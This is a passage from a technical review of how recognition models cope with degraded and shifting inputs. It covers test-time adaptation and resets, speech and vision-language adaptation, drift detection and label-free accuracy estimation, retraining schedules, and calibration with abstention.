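With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the average is spread evenly across them and 0 if it falls entirely on one class. The method resets layers when C rises above its running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and resets more of them the further C has risen. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards values that worked earlier in the stream.

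Partial resets can preserve useful learning. Over 20 rounds of the same four severe corruptions, a model with this scheme improved from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last, while the same model with RDumb's full resets stayed at about 36%. But Mishra found that moving every weight part of the way back to its original value did no better than RDumb, with both averaging 41.7%. Mishra's method leaves some of the damage in every layer, whereas fully resetting the last layers removes it where it is probably worst.

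The lead over RDumb is also smaller on other networks. With a vision transformer on the hard streams, ETA reached an accuracy of 24.5% with Lim and colleagues' resets and 23.3% with RDumb's. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of one hard stream, so the larger lead in the table may somewhat overstate their method's advantage. Still, their results show that the trigger need not be perfect. Resets improved accuracy even when an unusual batch set them off while the model was still adapting well, apparently because they interrupted a biased update.

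### Adapting to one input at a time

A doorbell camera or a voice assistant may have to respond to each input as it comes, which means a batch size of one and makes batch normalisation useless. Vision transformers avoid this problem because they normalise within each picture. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision transformer to compare adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, one picture at a time, with 5,000 pictures for each of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The average error rate was 55.8% without adaptation, 46.1% with SAR, 43.8% with Tent and 40.8% with RDumb.

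The paper's own method, SEGA, had an error rate of 37.1%. It blanks out about 10% and then 20% of each picture and measures how much the entropy of the prediction changes. If a running average of these changes rises to more than seven times its lowest value so far, SEGA restores the original weights. It also skips updates for the 20% of pictures with the smallest changes, because the model has little to learn from them.

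The resets matter much more than the choice of pictures. Without either, the same training loss gave an error rate of 62.2%, worse than no adaptation. Adding only the resets lowered it to 37.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, choosing pictures without resets gave an error rate of 67.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unadapted model.

Averages also hide periods when a model is practically useless, and someone relying on the model would care about those periods at least as much as the average. SAR's error rate was 82.0% in fog and 99.6% at low contrast, but 28.7% on the brightness changes that came between them.

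Doloriel and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by its results on ImageNet-C, which requires correct labels. An operator facing new conditions doesn't have those labels and may choose worse settings. SEGA kept its ImageNet-C settings on CIFAR-10-C and still had the lowest error rate, 10.8%, slightly below a rival method's 11.1%.

### How quickly a model can recover

Zhou and colleagues worked out how many batches a model needs to recover after the data change. Their theory makes four main assumptions:

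- A step that lowers the label-free loss, such as entropy, also tends to lower the true error. The strength of this link is α, and the theory allows for a limited bias.
- The weights stay close to their original values, in a region where both losses are smooth and the label-free loss is shaped like a bowl.
- The data change by only a limited amount from one batch to the next.
- The dependence between inputs fades quickly as they get further apart in time.

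Under these assumptions, the number of batches needed is roughly proportional to

K ÷ (B × α² × ε)

where B is the batch size, ε is the acceptable excess error and K measures how strongly neighbouring inputs depend on each other. A further factor grows slowly with the size of the change. The excess is relative to the best model that the label-free loss can lead to, which may itself make many mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also proved that no method relying only on noisy steps of this kind can do much better. Faster recovery therefore requires better information, such as some labels, rather than a cleverer way of taking the steps.

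The link α strongly affects recovery time because it is squared. In a simulation, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the recovery time from 77 steps to 19. Raising the batch size from 1 to 4 cut it from about 324 steps to 82. A larger batch helps less when neighbouring inputs are similar. K is 1 for independent inputs, but if the bound on the dependence between inputs shrinks to a quarter with each step, K is 5, and a batch of 64 helps only as much as about 13 independent pictures.

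The theory also gives a limit on the share of time a model spends above the acceptable error. The limit counts one recovery period at the start and one after each change in the data. If recovery takes 50 batches and a stream of 20,000 batches has 99 changes, these periods take up to 100 × 50 = 5,000 batches, or a quarter of the stream. The limit also includes a small allowance for failures at other times. When conditions change faster than the model can adapt, it never fully recovers.

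The theory doesn't cover collapse, because a collapsing model's weights don't stay close to their original values. Failure of the first assumption is still a useful warning sign. Zhou and colleagues measured a positive link between entropy and true error for Tent on ImageNet-C when classes were evenly mixed. The link was slightly negative in the long runs of one class that ruined Tent's accuracy. However, the size of the link is a poor guide to how much adaptation helps on different datasets. The link was 0.07 on CIFAR-10-C, where the gain was 23 points, and 0.71 on CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, where the gain was only 14. Measuring the link also requires labels, so an operator can't use it as a live alarm.

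### Speech recognisers

Speech methods usually adapt the model to a single recording, transcribe it and then restore the original weights, so errors can't accumulate from one recording to the next. SUTA (2022) and SGEM (2023) both depend on the recogniser's own confidence. SUTA reinforces confident predictions, and SGEM lowers a form of entropy calculated over the whole transcript.

Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, use outside evidence instead. Their method, ASR-TRA, produces one ordinary transcript and four with some randomness, after adding a short adjustable prompt to the decoder. A separate model called CLAP, which learned to match sounds with descriptions, scores how well each transcript fits the recording. The training loss is

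L = −Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ln P(yᵢ)

where rᵢ is the score of transcript yᵢ, r̄ is the average score and P(yᵢ) is the probability that the recogniser gives the transcript. If three transcripts score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle one alone. The recogniser then transcribes the recording again.

Fang and colleagues tested the methods on Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model, using audiobook readings in eight kinds of noise at 10 dB and speech from non-native English speakers. The table gives the WER in per cent and the average processing time per recording across the eight kinds of noise.

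| Test | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM | ASR-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of noise, average | 32.7 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
| Background voices only | 36.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 31.4 |
| Non-native accents | 32.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| 100 most confident transcripts in Gaussian noise | 83.6 | 122.4 | 63.0 | 45.2 |
| Seconds per recording | – | 1.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Learning from confidence can make a model worse, as the row for confident transcripts shows. Whisper tiny's most confident transcripts had a much higher WER than its 45.1% across all the recordings with Gaussian noise, perhaps because of repetition loops. SUTA then reinforced these mistakes and pushed the WER above 100%.

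CLAP scores are only a rough guide to transcript quality. Higher scores tended to accompany lower WER, but the rank correlation was only −0.43, so the transcript with the better score was often the worse one. Adding a large language model's assessment of the text lowered the WER of Whisper tiny in Gaussian noise only from 36.7% to 35.5%, and raised the time per recording from about half a second to more than four seconds. Assessing only the text may also favour hallucinations.

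Adaptation helped Whisper tiny more than moving to the next model size would have. That larger model, with nearly twice as many parameters, had a WER of 40.3% in the same noise without adaptation. Fang and colleagues did not test the even larger versions, which have less to gain from adaptation because they already handle noise much better.

### Vision-language models

Tent can also sharpen CLIP's choice between class names, but whether this improves accuracy depends on the type of corruption. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C images at the highest severity, resetting the model for each corruption. Tent raised CLIP's average accuracy slightly, from 24.5% to 25.2%. Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 22.5% on low-contrast images but fell from 11.1% to 5.2% on images with Gaussian noise.

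Tent's effect differed even more between corruptions on CIFAR-10-C. It lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 15.4% under Gaussian noise and raised it from 71.7% to 81.4% under defocus blur. This fits the earlier pattern, in which minimizing entropy helps a model that is mostly right and harms one that is mostly wrong.

Guha Majumdar and Saha's network gained most on noise, where recomputing the batch statistics accounted for 26 of the 28 points of improvement. The CLIP models in Zeng and colleagues' tests are vision transformers, which have no such statistics to recompute, so Tent could apply only the riskier half of its method.

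Zeng and colleagues' method, SubTTA, repairs the match between pictures and words before ordinary adaptation begins. It finds the main directions along which the class names' embeddings vary, then adjusts the image network until the picture embeddings vary along similar directions. It also discards the part of each picture embedding that lies outside those directions, since that part is more likely to describe the background or the damage than the object. SubTTA reached 32.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 21.2% on Gaussian noise, and beat the original CLIP on every corruption. When it received one picture at a time, accuracy rose only from 24.5% to 24.7%, even though it kept a memory of recent pictures.

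In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026) leave CLIP unchanged and train a small network from scratch for each picture. This network learns to reproduce CLIP's internal features at randomly chosen positions and layers. Its smoother version of those features then replaces CLIP's own when the picture is compared with the class names. They report a gain of 9.8% over plain CLIP on unusual versions of ImageNet. This gain is not comparable with the one Zeng and colleagues report, because they tested on corrupted pictures.

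### What adaptation costs in practice

Adaptation takes extra computing time because the model has to calculate changes to its weights as well as an answer. In Doloriel and colleagues' tests, the unadapted transformer took about 9 milliseconds per picture, RDumb 17 and SEGA 45. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so RDumb would keep up on that hardware but SEGA would not. Modi and colleagues' approach needs only one pass through the large model, but it still trains a small network for every picture.

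Waiting for a batch to fill adds delay. At 30 frames a second, a batch of 64 takes about two seconds and a batch of 200 almost seven, which is far too slow for braking a car. A system can answer immediately and update later, but its answers then come from a model adapted to slightly older conditions. Frames taken over two seconds would also be nearly identical, so even a large batch of them would be a poor sample. Most of these methods need access to the model's weights, so they can't be used with commercial services that return only an answer.

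The least visible drawback of adaptation is that the model in use no longer matches the one engineers tested. Maharana and colleagues point out that forgetting can remove abilities that developers had confirmed before deployment. If two cameras start with the same model, but one faces a motorway and the other a school, their models will have different weights after a week. An engineer investigating an accident would need the exact weights from the moment it happened, and rules on changing an approved model may also apply.

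Running the original model alongside the adapted one is a partial check. Lim and colleagues use the share of inputs on which the two disagree to measure how far conditions have moved. But engineers need labelled examples to tell which model is right, and they could also use those examples to retrain the model. Restoring the weights after every input means that each adaptation starts from the tested model, but the answer still comes from adapted weights that nobody has tested. If the method samples at random, as ASR-TRA does, the same recording can produce a different transcript the second time.

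## How can an operator detect drift, and when is retraining needed?

Drift is a change across many inputs over time, so no single input can reveal it. One hazy picture from a traffic camera may only mean fog, but if hazy pictures become more common month after month, the lens may be wearing out. An operator who has correct labels for some inputs can track the error rate directly. Without labels, the operator can only look for changes in the inputs or the model's outputs, which don't reliably show whether accuracy has fallen. Operators therefore usually need to check the model regularly on newly labelled inputs. For a model that stays fixed between updates, retraining on a schedule is a reasonable default.

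### Watching the error rate

Gama and colleagues published the best-known method, the drift detection method (DDM), in 2004. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives its formulas. After each labelled input, the program updates the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation

s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of labelled inputs so far. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when

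p + s ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

A warning comes earlier, when the sum reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ.

Suppose a model gets 5% of its first 1,000 labelled inputs wrong. The standard deviation is then 0.69%, and the alarm level is 5% + 3 × 0.69%, or 7.07%. If the error rate jumps to 9% after that, p rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 inputs. After about 570 more inputs, the model has made 101 errors in 1,570, so p is 6.45%, s is 0.62%, and p + s just reaches the alarm level. The warning would have come about 220 inputs after the jump. These delays are typical, but chance can make them longer or shorter.

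*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains that the program starts building a new model at the warning, while the old one stays in use. In the example, the new model would have about 350 labelled inputs by the alarm. That may be enough for a simple classifier but is very little for a large neural network.

DDM reacts more slowly the longer a model has worked well. After 10,000 inputs with 5% errors, the same jump to 9% would take about 1,240 further inputs to set off the alarm. Later methods rely less on old results. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes RDDM, which discards old results, and FHDDM, which compares the error rate in a sliding window with the lowest rate so far. ADWIN, from 2007, keeps a window of recent results and signals drift if the error rates in its older and newer parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. According to *Automatic Learning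 to Detect Concept Drift* (2021), the size of the compared windows adjusts automatically.

*From XAI to MLOps* (2024) points out that DDM cannot detect a change that affects only the inputs. This is often an advantage for an operator who mainly cares about accuracy, because DDM raises no alarm for harmless changes.

### Comparing inputs without labels

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The common Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each set that lies below a given value, and finds the value at which the two shares differ most. In the toy speech detector, the air conditioner adds 0.5 to every score, which makes the largest gap about 0.19. With 100 old scores and 100 new ones, chance alone produces a gap that large only about 5% of the time, so the test would often detect the change.

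A picture has thousands of pixels, so engineers first reduce it to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of doing this on small pictures of digits and objects. The most sensitive method ran an ordinary classifier on the pictures and tested each of its ten class probabilities separately. Each test could raise a false alarm, so the researchers set its significance level at 0.5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The table shows how often this method detected changes such as noise, rotation and a shortage of one class.

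| Size of the change | 100 new pictures | 1,000 new pictures | 10,000 new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The test assumes that the inputs are independent, but inputs from a live stream rarely are. A thousand consecutive video frames may be nearly identical, so a test that treats them as 1,000 separate pictures will raise false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem to later work. An operator can reduce it by sampling frames far apart in time and comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days.

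### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator who detects a change still doesn't know how many more mistakes the model is making. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that calibration often fails under shift. In tests on radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that this estimate generally got worse as the mix of predicted classes changed. The paper's own method uses the class frequencies in the training data as its reference, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. The method would presumably do worse if the real class frequencies changed.

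*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses a confidence threshold to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 labelled test pictures. The operator finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceed, say 70%. If only 780 of 1,000 new pictures exceed 70%, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The estimate is close if the share of new pictures above the threshold roughly matches the share classified correctly, even if 70% confidence does not mean a 70% chance of being right.

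On ImageNet-C, these estimates were off by 2.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for average confidence. The average error was 10 to 20 points, depending on the data set, when the classes contained kinds of object that were absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds in a "dog" class.

Another method compares several networks. It relies on the trend used to measure effective robustness, which is often a straight line:

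Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rate at which two networks give the same answer follows almost the same line. An operator can measure agreement without labels, fit a and b to it, and use them to estimate the new accuracy. For CIFAR-10 pictures in artificial fog, agreement gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. These values predict that a network with 95% accuracy on clear pictures will have 88.3% in fog, compared with 87.4% from the line fitted to the networks' true accuracies.

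The table shows the estimates' average error in percentage points. The agreement column shows the error for a refined version that also uses each network's agreement with the others.

| New data | Agreement | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Small pictures with snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
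| Photographs from wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

For the tissue and wildlife images, the agreement rates did not form a clear line. An operator could notice this without labels and distrust the estimate. The method needs at least three networks, though copies saved at different stages of one training run also worked. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to foundation models.

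### Changes that no unlabelled test can detect

A change in p(y|x) can leave the pictures unchanged, for example when a factory tightens its rules and starts counting short scratches as defects. A test that uses only the pictures and the model's outputs then raises an alarm equally often before and after the change. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, its chance of detecting the new rule is also 5%, and more data or a better statistic would not raise it.

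Garg and colleagues proved more generally that even someone who knew the training distribution and the new p(x) perfectly could not work out a model's accuracy on the new data without assumptions that determine the new p(y|x). Assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is enough, but the same unlabelled data can fit either assumption and imply a different accuracy under each. Every method in the table above therefore depends on the shift being of a suitable kind, which an operator can confirm only with labels.

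### Harmless changes that set off alarms

Drift tests also commonly react strongly to harmless changes. If a livelier meeting raises the share of speech in the toy room from 50% to 75%, the largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 0.24, more than the 0.19 caused by the air conditioner. Yet the livelier meeting leaves the detector's error rate at 2.3%, while the air conditioner raises it to about 8%.

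Rabanser and colleagues found the same problem in real pictures. They took a collection of photographs showing objects from all sides, and used half of the viewing angles as the old data and the other half as the new. Their tests detected the change, although the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set lean slightly. Outside image recognition, Dasari's *When to Retrain* (2026) found that 190 of 428 features in a set of payment records had shifted, with no consistent loss of accuracy in detecting fraud.

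Newer monitors try to react only to shifts that make the model worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that provably ignores harmless shifts under certain assumptions about how the data change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests another on models for tabular data. Moving the inputs along the boundary between classes does no harm, and in a controlled example the monitor ignored small moves of this kind but raised false alarms on large ones. If some labels are available, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average loss has risen too far, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. To keep labeling costs down, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling only the new inputs that look least like the old ones and checking whether the model gets them right.

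Many monitors track a network's internal features on the assumption that a large change signals a problem. In September 2026, Kovalev and Manocha tested this assumption in *Quieter Than the Room* on eight speech encoders, including two from Whisper. They added sounds such as church bells and white noise to recordings and measured how far each recording's average features moved, using one minus the cosine similarity. They also measured how much accuracy fell in recognising words, speakers, emotions and spoken commands.

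When sounds lasted throughout the recording, those that shifted the features most also tended to harm recognition most, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. When the researchers put the same sound either over the speech or in the pauses, the placement with the larger feature shift often harmed recognition less. At an SNR of 20 dB, dense sounds raised the word error rate (WER) by 5.6 points during speech and by only 0.5 points in pauses, even though they shifted the features more in pauses. Emotion recognition depended less on where the sound was.

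A likely explanation is that a task uses only some directions in the feature space. If a program scores features e as w·e + b, a movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however large it is. Kovalev and Manocha did not test this explanation. They compared each noisy recording with its clean copy, which an operator doesn't have, so a live monitor would probably be a worse guide to accuracy. Feature movement can help an operator rank kinds of noise or choose recordings to label, but it is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen.

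### How fast accuracy falls

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy decays over time on real, dated data. They trained a classifier to tell male from female pupils in American school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1969, then tested it on later ones. Its accuracy was 98.0% on held-out portraits from the training years and 79.5% on the later ones. In the worst period it was 63.1%, when guessing would score about 50%. The accuracy of a land-use classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2015 fell only from 58.1% to 54.1% on images from 2016 and 2017.

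Accuracy did not fall steadily. It was higher on yearbooks from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so an operator can't safely predict next year's drop in accuracy from last year's. None of the 12 special training methods in the study was consistently better than ordinary training. The best one on yearbooks scored 84.3%, but its gain over ordinary training was smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs of ordinary training, and it had no advantage on satellite images.

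*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) repeated the yearbook test with many cut-off years. The accuracy of medium and large convolutional networks fell by almost 14 points on future years, from about 93% to 79%. Networks that kept features learned from other large image collections lost 7.9 to 10.4 points but were less accurate to begin with. The simplest network lost only 7.1 points but ended at about 62%, so a small loss is not enough to recommend a model.

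Retraining can recover only the accuracy lost to outdated knowledge. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that accuracy on yearbook portraits drops around 1970 partly because later portraits are harder to classify, since accuracy also declined for models trained on those years. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the shift itself. An operator can check how much accuracy retraining would recover in a particular system by training a trial model on recent data.

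### How many labels a check needs

To measure accuracy p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

randomly chosen inputs. For a margin of 2 percentage points and an accuracy of about 90%, this gives 865. At 95% accuracy it is 457, and at 50%, the worst case, 2,401. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many labels. If the operator compares two such checks, both are uncertain, so the margin on the change is 2.8 points.

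The formula assumes independent inputs, so 865 neighbouring video frames are not enough. Words in the same recording are also related, so a WER check should sample many recordings. To measure night accuracy to within two points, an operator needs a full sample of night pictures, because an overall average can hide a serious loss at night.

Labels often arrive late. Suppose a model handles 10,000 inputs a day, people label 100 of them, and each label takes two weeks to arrive. The DDM alarm in the earlier example needed 570 labelled inputs from after the change, so it would come about 20 days after the change. With four extra errors per 100 inputs, the model would have made nearly 8,000 extra mistakes by then. Estimates made without labels are useful during this wait if the operator treats them as a reason to label more inputs quickly, not as proof of harm.

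### Schedules and alarms

Dasari compared retraining rules in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiment, the data changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 artificial examples, and a simple linear classifier could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after the change, in per cent.

| When the classifier retrained | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
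|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| When ADWIN signalled drift | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The alarms did badly because they used the limited number of retrainings poorly. Chance fluctuations set off the error threshold, which used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change. ADWIN was not sensitive enough, and under gradual drift it used only 30% of its retrainings because the error rate never jumped sharply enough. The alarms' small lead under recurring drift could be due to chance.

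The experiment's design somewhat favoured scheduled retraining, because placing the change at the halfway point guaranteed that about half of the scheduled retrainings came after it. The design also helped the drift alarms, because labels arrived immediately. When the classifier also learned from each labelled example as it arrived, the choice of retraining rule made no practical difference. Learning from each example this way requires prompt labels, unlike the label-free adaptation methods, which can collapse.

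Drift alarms do better than fixed schedules when updates are expensive. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a model retrained every year for nine years had a ranking score of 0.661, where guessing scores 0.5, at a cost of 45 units. Updates triggered by drift gave a score of 0.641 at a cost of 12 units. The paper lists these updates as one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost 7 units on its scale, so one of the figures is wrong, but the saving is large either way. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), models that forecast computer capacity were retrained half as often with a drift alarm as on a monthly schedule, and their forecasts were usually better. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a program that used delayed labels to learn when to retrain beat a schedule with the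 same number of updates.

None of these comparisons used speech or pictures, so they are only indirect evidence for recognition models. It is sensible to retrain on a schedule to handle slow changes and in response to an alarm for sudden ones, such as a replaced camera, though Dasari did not test this combination.

The decay rate can set the schedule. If accuracy falls by d points a month and retraining restores it, the average loss with an interval of T months is dT/2 points. If each retraining costs C and each lost point costs c a month, the cheapest interval is

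T = √(2C ÷ (c × d))

If retraining costs $2,000, each lost point costs $500 a month and the model loses half a point a month, the best interval between retrainings is four months. The interval also has to be longer than the time needed to train and install a model. In Dasari's simulation, retraining was scheduled every 500 examples but took 520 examples to complete, so half of the scheduled retrainings were lost.

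### Forgetting old conditions

A model retrained only on winter pictures may do worse when summer returns. Researchers measure this forgetting by comparing the model's current error on old data with its lowest earlier error on the same data. In the Wild-Time satellite test, training on all the years together gave 54.1% accuracy on future images, while updating the model one period at a time gave 44.3%. But on the yearbooks, updating in steps was slightly more accurate, at 82.0% compared with 79.5% for training on all the years together.

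The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) by default takes about a third of each batch from the original kind of data, a third from the new data and a third from earlier updates. *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (2024) is stricter, requiring that training CLIP to recognise a rare condition such as fog not raise the loss on any protected older task. An operator can apply the same rule by testing each new model on stored examples of night, snow and other past conditions before installing it.

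Comparisons of such remedies depend on how researchers divide the stream into training periods. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, trained a forecasting model on 40 weeks of network traffic, cut into periods of 9, 30 or 44 days. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, had the highest error of four methods with 9-day periods and the lowest with 44-day periods. Updating the model without a safeguard caused almost no forgetting with 9-day or 30-day periods but a great deal with 44-day periods.

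Some differences between methods were tiny, and the researchers rescaled the data separately in each period, so error sizes cannot be compared across the three divisions. The data were also not speech or images, but the change in ranking is still a reason for caution. An operator who plans to retrain monthly should compare methods on monthly periods, then repeat the comparison with the boundaries moved by a week or two.

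## Can a model tell when an input is too poor to trust?

A model can only partly detect when an input is too poor to trust. Drift alarms monitor a whole stream of inputs, but a recognition system also has to decide whether to act on each picture or recording as it arrives. The usual guide is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Confidence is fairly informative on clean and mildly degraded inputs, but becomes less so as degradation worsens. Separate checks can catch some of the remaining errors, but they also reject some good inputs.

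### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, researchers group test inputs by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows an invented classifier that has the same confidences on 1,000 pictures whether they are clear, blurred or foggy.

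| Confidence | Pictures | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, blurred | Accuracy, foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 55% | 100 | 55% | 40% | 70% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₛ ÷ N) × |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

where nₛ is the number of inputs in group s and N is the total. It is zero for the clear pictures, 16.5 percentage points for the blurred ones and 19.5 for the foggy ones.

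A low ECE does not make confidence useful. If the classifier were right on 70% of foggy pictures and reported 70% confidence for every one, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

### Calibration on degraded inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study showing that corruption harms calibration. It tested image classifiers on 16 corruptions at five severities, and calibration got worse as severity rose for every method. The table shows the ECE in percentage points. A quarter of the corrupted test sets had an ECE above the "upper quartile" value.

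| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw class scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples, which are usually clean.

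The toy speech detector shows why a correction fitted on clean data can fail. Its probabilities are already right in a quiet room, so fitting on clean data gives a temperature T of 1. With interference at 0 dB, the probabilities are too high and the right T is 5. No single temperature suits both conditions, because in the quiet room a T of 5 would give 69% at a score of 0.5, where 98% is correct.

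An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Their predictions tend to be similar on pictures like those in training and to differ on damaged ones, so the average confidence falls on damaged pictures. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 40%, the ensemble gives 75%. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks provided most of the benefit, though five take five times as much computation as one.

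Newer models don't all follow the 2019 pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent classifiers were underconfident on clean ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older vision transformer. As corruption grew, the recent models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which brought the two closer together and lowered their ECE even though they made more mistakes.

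Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean pictures to 1.6 points. But the same kind of correction raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5, compared with no correction. The correction had removed underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the corruption. When Hekler and colleagues retrained their models on photographs of skin, ECE rose with corruption for all of them, as in the older pattern.

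Results on satellite images are much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top. With artificial cloud at severity 3, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.4 points on clean pictures to 40.0 under this cloud. With temperature scaling, the error under cloud was still 40.3. Ensembles helped only a little, perhaps because the five members shared an encoder and differed only in the final classifier.

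On medical images, a model's calibration can fail even when it still separates the classes well. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), standard corrections cut expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 54% to 77% on clean tests. Corrupting skin images raised ECE by 11.3 points for one encoder and 9.4 for another, although both still separated the classes well.

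Large general models can be overconfident too. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corruption lowered Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. When models reasoned step by step, six of the eight with confidence data stayed at or near 100% confidence at every level of corruption. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that vision-language models are severely miscalibrated when the image is missing, even where accuracy stays fairly high.

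Whisper's calibration holds up better in ordinary noise. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that calibration stayed fairly stable down to an SNR of about −5 to −10 dB, although errors began to rise quickly below 0 dB. Between −18 and −5 dB, which is much harsher than ordinary noisy conversation, 11.1% of the word pieces were wrong despite a confidence of at least 70%. However, they had removed obvious hallucinations before measuring confidence.

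### Refusing the least confident answers

A system that abstains answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the input to a person or a fallback. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

In the invented example, the classifier gets 135 of the 1,000 clear pictures wrong, an error rate of 13.5%. The 100 pictures with the lowest confidence include 45 of those errors. Refusing those pictures leaves 90 errors in 900 answers, or 10.0%. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, at three points on the curve for each condition.

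| Coverage | Clear | Blurred | Foggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

Rejecting low-confidence inputs still helps on the blurred pictures, because the model makes more errors when its confidence is lower, even though its confidence scores are all too high. It doesn't help in fog, where confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

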